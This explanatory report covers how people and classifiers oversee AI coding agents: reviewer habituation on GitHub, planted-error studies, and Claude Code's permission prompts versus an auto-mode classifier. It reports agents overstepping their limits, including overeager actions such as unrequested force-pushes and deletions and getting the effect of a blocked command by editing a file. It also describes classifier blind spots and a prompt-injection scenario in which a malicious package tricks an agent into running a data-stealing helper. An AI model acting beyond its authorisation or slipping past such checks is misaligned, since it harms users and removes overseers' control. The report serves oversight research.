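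The rest may come from who is in each group. The median reviewer did 17 reviews, but 52 people did 50 or more. If the groups are based on a count of each person's reviews, someone who stopped at 17 can't appear in the last group, so that group contains only the more active reviewers. Suppose Ben does 10 reviews with a steady approval rate of 20%, while a colleague does 200 with a steady rate of 50%. The later groups would contain only the colleague's reviews, so approval would seem to rise with experience even though neither person had changed.

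Comparing each reviewer's early and late reviews avoids that problem. Pooling all the reviews in each half shows a rise from 30.1% to 36.8%, but still gives active reviewers more weight. Weighting all reviewers equally gives averages of 30.5% and 36.6%, so an increase of about six points is the safest estimate.

### Better agents, justified trust or less reading

The agents may have improved, so that more of their work deserved approval. Reviewers may have learned when they could trust an agent. Or reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many harmless changes. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, but say they can't rule out the other two explanations.

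The main evidence is the number of comments that reviewers attach to particular lines of code, which fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first experience group to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers also wrote 28% fewer words. Those whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have approved more while inspecting the code just as thoroughly.

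Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens the case. An approval probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so approvals would tend to rise as comments fall under any of the three explanations. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly spend less time checking its work.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them. The longer wait is plausible, but the records contain only the total time, so they can't confirm that reviewers spent less time reading.

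In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written pull requests in the same projects. By June, the rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' was about ten points higher. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, or so busy that they approved everything, both rates should have risen.

This comparison doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them predict a change specific to agents. It also covers reviewers only as a group, since too few had enough reviews in both periods to compare individually. The mix of work could also have changed. If developers started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the hard ones, approval would rise for agents' pull requests and fall for people's. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but pull requests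 of the same size can differ in difficulty.

Two further checks are at best suggestive that the reviewers themselves changed. In a statistical model, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, but the two are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. That fits a change in the reviewers, but it could also happen if all three agents improved, and their developers did release updates that year.

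Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, provide some evidence on whether the agents improved. They tracked the share of each agent's pull requests that projects merged, counting only those that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Devin's share rose by 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks, while Copilot's and Codex's stayed roughly flat. But the rise in approval was largest for Copilot, at 9.1 points, and Devin's rise of 3.8 points could be due to chance. If better code were driving the approvals, Devin's approval should probably have risen more than Copilot's.

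That is modest evidence against the first explanation, because the Copilot data cover only 11 weeks and merge rates depend on the same reviewers whose judgment is in question. Copilot's pull requests also averaged almost five reviews each, so settling them in fewer rounds of review would raise the approval rate per review without changing how many were merged.

### What a measure of quality would add

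To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many faulty changes agents submitted over time and how many of these changes the reviewers approved. If the agents improved, the share of faulty submissions should fall. If reviewers stopped looking, they should catch a smaller share of the faults. If reviewers learned when to trust an agent, they should catch about the same share as before with less effort.

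A team that counts only the faults that get through review could miss a drop in the share that reviewers catch. Suppose that early in the year ten of every 100 submissions are faulty and reviewers catch five. Later, the agents improve and only six of every 100 are faulty, but reviewers catch just one. Five faults get through both times, so the merged code looks no worse, although the detection rate has fallen from 50% to 17%. The team would discover this only when an agent submitted more faulty changes than usual.

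Experts could measure both by rechecking a random sample of early and late submissions, including rejected ones, without knowing the dates or the original decisions. Seven months may also be too coarse a scale, since detection fell within a single session in research on permission prompts in Claude Code.

Existing studies mostly track code after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired something an earlier one had broken, using human annotators and an AI judge to confirm the link. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

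Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reverted 11.5% of people's merged changes within 90 days, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Codex did much better than people on reverts, but it had the highest rate of follow-up fixes among the agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that choices such as how long to follow the code can determine whether agents do better than people. The results for reverts and follow-up fixes are also averages, so they don't show whether agents' code was improving while approvals rose.

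### Who reviews agents' pull requests

The 400 reviewers left an unusually large number of reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined all 33,596 pull requests by agents in the popular-projects part of AIDev and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. People visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

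Codex accounts for much of the missing review. It wrote about two-thirds of these pull requests, and 42.9% of its pull requests were merged in less than a minute, compared with 0.1% of Copilot's, according to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026). A minute is hardly long enough to read a typical one, with 68 changed lines. But someone may have read the code before the pull request existed. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't separate pull requests that agents opened on their own from those that a person told them to open.

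Projects also don't seem to give agents' pull requests less human attention. In projects with both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues found a person visibly involved in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix the formatting, compared with under 2% on human-written work. A person might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a failed test.

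Recorded activity can therefore understate or overstate human judgment. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so a reviewer who read every line and approved it silently would not appear in their figures. Someone who wrote "lgtm" (looks good to me) without opening the file would count as a human reviewer. Their figures also can't be compared directly with the 68% human coverage at the company with the doubling target, because that number included silent approvals.

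In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 pull requests by AI agents in Python projects that people had merged or closed without comment. They ran automatic checks on the code and concluded that the results didn't differ enough between accepted and rejected changes to explain the decisions. But among Codex's pull requests, which made up nearly all of the sample, 46.6% of the rejected ones added quality problems, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. Some of the people who left no comment may therefore have read the code, or at least looked at the output of similar tools.

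### What the extra submissions cost maintainers

Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, are often unpaid and can't control how many strangers send them code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) used activity from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 activity for 294 popular projects, assuming earlier trends continued. Pull requests came in 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the merge rate was 18% lower than expected. The forecast has no comparison group without AI, so other changes that year could explain some of these differences.

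The average increase is 6.8%, but the burden is uneven. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports had reduced the valid share from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, and people still had to read the invalid ones.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from a handful in early 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two received over 40% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed pull requests that maintainers closed without using one of the labels or title words it looked for.

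Projects merged fewer than 1% of the marked pull requests, and the median time to close one was about six hours. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, and in another 117 the only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Refusals with so little explanation are as hard to audit as unexplained approvals. A mistaken refusal usually does less damage to the software than a mistaken approval, though it may drive away a future contributor.

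*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, not all of them volunteers. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

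Most respondents set conditions before they start a detailed review. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Vague AI-written descriptions lead 65% to postpone or skip a pull request, and 51% do the same with very large pull requests that the author hasn't split up. Only 19% apply the same criteria no matter who wrote the code.

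These conditions are quick to check, but an agent can meet some of them without producing good code. It can write a clear description of a change that doesn't work. Tests added with a fix can also pass whether or not the fix does anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up slow software, found that in most merged fixes the added tests also passed on the old code.

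Software could also help sort pull requests. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests from agents would attract the most reviews and comments, using features such as size and file type. The top-ranked fifth contained 69% of the most demanding ones. This would help maintainers plan their time, but a change that needs little review effort can still be dangerous. The change that removed the invoice check at Ana's agency, for example, would probably have ranked low because reviewers would have had little to say about it.

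Maintainers seem more willing to restrict what enters the queue than to find more people to review it, much as Naito recommends. In a second survey, of 229 open-source practitioners, Afroz and colleagues found that 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them, while only 34% were likely to share the sorting among more people. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were more lenient towards newcomers they suspected of submitting AI work and then disappearing. Over half would ask them to show that they understood the change, and only 13% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output.

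*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most of the same respondents said they initially trust AI-written code less than code written by people, which is hard to reconcile with the rising approvals. When a change was meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, and the tests passed, 52% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation and only 20% an AI's. The survey may have exaggerated this gap, because the questions about people always came first and those about AI put more emphasis on explanation. It was also anonymous, so nobody can compare respondents' answers with their approvals, although some respondents may be among the 400 reviewers. Reviewers may also be less cautious when working through a long queue than when answering a questionnaire, and a reviewer whose attention had slipped could still sincerely give cautious answers.

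## Doctors and programmers tested with planted errors

Approval rates, comment counts and survey answers don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers can measure this directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. In experiments with doctors and programmers, people who had AI-generated text to work from typically missed at least half of the planted errors.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

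More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors online. The doctor edits each draft if necessary and sends it, so the inbox works as a review queue.

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested 20 primary care doctors in a simulated inbox and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor handled 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. The errors were a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug.

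Only one of the 20 doctors caught all four errors. At least 13 missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Carla's edits to a batch therefore don't prove that she caught the incorrect sentence.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, and the researchers suggest this reliability may have made the doctors less vigilant.

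Medical Economics gives no results for doctors who wrote their own replies, so it isn't clear how many of these errors the drafts caused. A doctor writing without a draft might also give outdated vaccine advice. The patients were fictitious too, and doctors may take more care with real ones.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results partly support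 having senior people approve risky changes, though even the most experienced radiologists rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

### Reviewing code with an AI's comments

People approving code may also be able to read an AI's review of the change, as reviewers often could at the company with the doubling target.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how such comments affect human reviewers. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Most of the issues made the program harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The rest, about a fifth of the issues in Java and a third in Python, were faults in what the program did.

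The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written that review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers it was automatically generated.

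| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review made the developers' reports longer without helping them find more of the planted issues. On average they kept 89% of the issues it raised, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, averaging 1.6 for the additional issues and 2.2 for the planted ones. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

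The lack of improvement is surprising because ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. People without help found half of all the planted issues. If the developers given ChatGPT's reviews had found half of the issues it missed, they would have reached about 71%. They may have fallen short because ChatGPT listed the easy issues they would have found anyway. But *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found little overlap when ChatGPT reviewed 179 real pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

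Tufano and colleagues think the developers concentrated on the places that ChatGPT had pointed to. They infer this from where people commented, because they didn't track eye movements. In one program for converting numbers, three people working without help found eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three people who started from ChatGPT's review found three such issues. A second reviewer is most useful when they look in different places from the first, so when a team requires two approvals, the second reviewer probably adds less if both start from the same AI review.

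Even the complete review didn't save time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem in randomised trials at Meta. When an AI wrote a fix in response to a reviewer's comment, reviewers felt responsible for checking the fix too, and reviews took longer. The delay went away when Meta showed the fixes to code authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

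With 24 reviews per condition, Tufano and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their statistical model is compatible with ChatGPT's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. If reviewers would otherwise find 50% of the issues, they would find between about 33% and 66% with ChatGPT's review. Tufano and colleagues asked for replications, but nobody seems to have published a direct one with newer models.

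AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 open-source pull requests that each contained a known bug. Claude Opus 4.6 named the bug among its five most serious comments in 47.7% of cases. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 did so in 71.9%. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, so it could have added to whatever human review those changes received. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. The scores don't penalise false alarms, and the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

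Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers alone, so their study doesn't show how people would use the AI's comments, but it suggests that the 50% result is out of date. If an AI review identifies 72% of the faults and developers keep most of its comments, they should find more than half of the faults. But they may still look mainly at the code the AI comments on, and then their detection rate would be little better than the AI's own. They would mostly miss the same faults as the AI, which are the ones a human reviewer is most needed for. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments. That wouldn't save time either, but the person would at least search the code without being steered.

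Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code seems to have only a modest effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. Participants looked up to 60% longer at passages labelled as AI-written, but their eye movements didn't suggest a more thorough reading. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code as better and more secure when a principal engineer had supposedly written it.

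Both teams planted faults in the code, but neither measured whether participants found them. Butler and colleagues noticed that some engineers left no comments on faulty code, and required later participants to leave at least one. A software team could do the same to prevent silent approvals, though a reviewer can comment on a variable's name and still miss a bug next to it.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

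Errors were common in these experiments. More than a fifth of the doctors' drafts contained errors, and every program that Tufano and colleagues used had at least one planted issue. In a real queue, most changes may be sound, and research on visual search suggests that reviewers do worse when errors are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Training doesn't remove it, and later studies found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

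One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, is that they get used to pressing the button for "nothing there" and sometimes press it too early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. All three explanations could also apply to someone who has approved a hundred good changes in a row, or a long run of harmless permission prompts from a coding agent.

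Code review differs from luggage screening in ways that could matter. People searching for a T or a gun know what shape to look for, but a code reviewer may have to notice that a line checking an invoice's owner is missing. Reviewers also have to understand code rather than just scan it, so the 30% figure isn't a reliable estimate for pull requests. But the effect also appears when drivers look for road hazards, which vary a good deal, so it would be surprising if code reviewers didn't show it too.

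Despite this effect, fewer faults get through when the agent is more reliable, though people are more likely to miss each one that remains. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 images at 50% prevalence, and three of the ten targets at 1%.

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, or split the image in half. Filming people improved their detection in general but didn't shrink the effect. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. If the same holds for code, disabling the "Approve" button for two minutes would do little good.

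### Planting errors in a working queue

Planting more targets does help. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained one. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays and told the students afterwards whether each had contained a T. Students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any false alarms. They also took about 8% longer to answer on displays without a T.

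The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. People searching for both Ts and Os improved more at finding whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to items that resembled the planted letter, though they didn't inspect more items. If Ana's agency planted only missing permission checks, Ben might get better at spotting those but not wrong prices.

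Many countries require airports to use a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain.

A planted error can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the agency plants 40 errors in a month's pull requests, and its reviewers find 26 of them, or 65%. In the same month they find 13 real errors. If they caught 65% of those as well, the number of real errors was

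13 ÷ (26/40) = 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20

so about seven real errors got through.

The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the planted ones are easier, the agency will think its reviewers are better than they are. If the reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there were 26 and they missed 13, almost twice the estimate. A person who plants errors in a hurry will probably choose obvious ones, such as a reversed comparison, while an agent's worst mistakes may look reasonable.

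The agency could get more realistic errors by putting back bugs that it has already fixed. Yang and colleagues built their test from a project's past bugs in much this way, and they recommend that teams test AI reviewers on past bugs from their own code. Old bugs are a biased sample, though, because somebody found each of them, and the ones that are hardest to find may still be in the code.

Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. A result of 26 out of 40 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 78%, which corresponds to between 17 and 26 real errors. If Carla finds six of ten false descriptions planted in a batch, the range is roughly 31% to 83%. A batch that small might reveal an approver who reads nothing, but it can't distinguish a fairly good one from a mediocre one. The agency would need to combine several months of results, ideally with separate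 figures for the most dangerous kinds of error.

Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors, hidden from the reviewers, and remove each one before it can reach customers. Planted errors also make faults more common in the queue, and Becker and colleagues found that this alone improved detection. A team that measures a 65% detection rate during a month of testing may therefore do worse once the testing stops. It is safest to keep planting errors, as airports do. If the agency submitted its 40 errors as separate pull requests, reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take ten of its reviewers' 240 hours a month.

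## Permission prompts in Claude Code: people and a classifier compared

People review a drafted reply or a pull request after the AI system has finished writing it, but coding agents also ask for approval of individual actions while they work. Suppose Ana asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to delete some old test invoices. Before running a command on her computer, the agent stops and shows it to her. She can allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse.

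Ben can't make up for a bad answer to a permission prompt by reviewing the code later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in that code.

In March 2026, Claude Code asked the user about every file edit and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That announcement introduced auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic justified the switch with figures on how people had been answering the prompts and an experiment that compared people with the classifier.

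### What users approve and refuse

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. Ana refuses those ten and 20 harmless ones, while a colleague refuses 30 harmless ones and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of commands.

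Automated reviewers don't get bored, yet they approve requests about as often as people do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4%, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Each product sends a different mix of actions for review, so these rates aren't exact benchmarks for Claude Code, but they suggest that few requests should be refused.

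The 39% rejection rate for plans also needs careful interpretation. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so Ana can compare it with what she wanted. Rejecting it may only mean that she'd like a different version, and asking for one takes little effort before the work has begun. A command is harder to read, and she has little reason to refuse it unless it would do harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Rejecting a plan is usually closer to refusing an approach. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% shows that users are willing to push back when they want something different, which makes it less likely that they approve commands just to be polite or to finish quickly.

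Standing permissions are better evidence that people aren't checking commands, because a user who sets one stops seeing the prompts it covers. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks, and about 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

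Some of those clicks may involve little thought. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. "Don't ask again" can turn an approval given by a tired user into a rule that applies for months.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and also give their agents more freedom. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reports, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

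### One dangerous command per tester

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

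The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A team that let either the person or the classifier block a command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone would have caught, but someone would have had to answer every prompt. A team that required both to object would have stopped only 137.

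People blocked six of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it caught. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so people were an even poorer backup than their overall rate suggests.

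Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers seem to have habituated within a single session, whereas the GitHub reviewers did so over months. But Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

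Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed five out of six. Showing fewer prompts would be of limited help if people don't understand the commands or don't expect any of them to matter.

These testers had good reason not to expect it. The project wasn't theirs, and deleting everything in a disposable test environment would do little harm. Ana would probably look harder at a command that could wipe the agency's own database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but probably not enough to outweigh having nothing to lose.

 

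Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its account doesn't list the commands. If they resembled the dangers named in the classifier's instructions, the classifier had an advantage. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that the classifier let through and asks for more independent confirmation.

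People did much better in an independent experiment with different prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

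Yan used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third contained something to object to. The actions were also milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. So neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a general human detection rate. The gap between them suggests that detection depends heavily on whether the prompt states the consequence and how often anything is wrong.

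### How the classifier decides

Most actions don't reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that reading and searching files need no check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without one, because the user can review and undo them later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also suspends the broad standing permissions that many users had set, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

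The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Cursor's classifier, by contrast, can open a script to check what it does before deciding.

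More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or switching off security logs. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. If a user says "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code) and the agent tries to delete the copies on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Ana's request to clear out test invoices wouldn't authorise a command that empties the whole invoice table.

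A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors with and without this slower check.

| | Quick filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
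| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. The slower check reduces false alarms from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic chose the version that interrupts less, which is understandable in a product meant to replace constant prompts, but a bank might prefer the one that misses less.

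The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Ana knows what she meant by a request like that, so she is best placed to catch this kind of mistake, provided she reads the permission prompt.

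When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The users had all agreed to share their data. The model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

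This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic suggests manual mode for sensitive work, so those sessions may have had more live databases within reach. The percentages also depend on how many sessions each mode had flagged. Suppose there were equally many sessions in both modes, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. (Those counts are invented.)

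Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's reviewer performed similarly, catching 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in the company's own tests, though Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security.

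The results were far worse in a test by outside researchers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 system administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was deliberately vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

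Ji and colleagues don't think this result contradicts the 17% figure, because their tasks were so different from ordinary use. They also tested the version from before Apollo's exercise. But vague requests are common, and the result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier's main weakness is judging consent. The classifier seems to be good at recognising plainly dangerous commands, and much less reliable when the danger depends on what the user intended. The 1,053 testers saw only plainly dangerous commands, so their experiment compares people with the classifier on the kind of command the classifier handles best.

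Some dangers can get past both people and classifiers. Willison imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals data, but the command looks like routine setup, so neither Ana nor a classifier could detect the theft from the text.

### Which actions to leave to a person

Anthropic said in its engineering post that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default five months later, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

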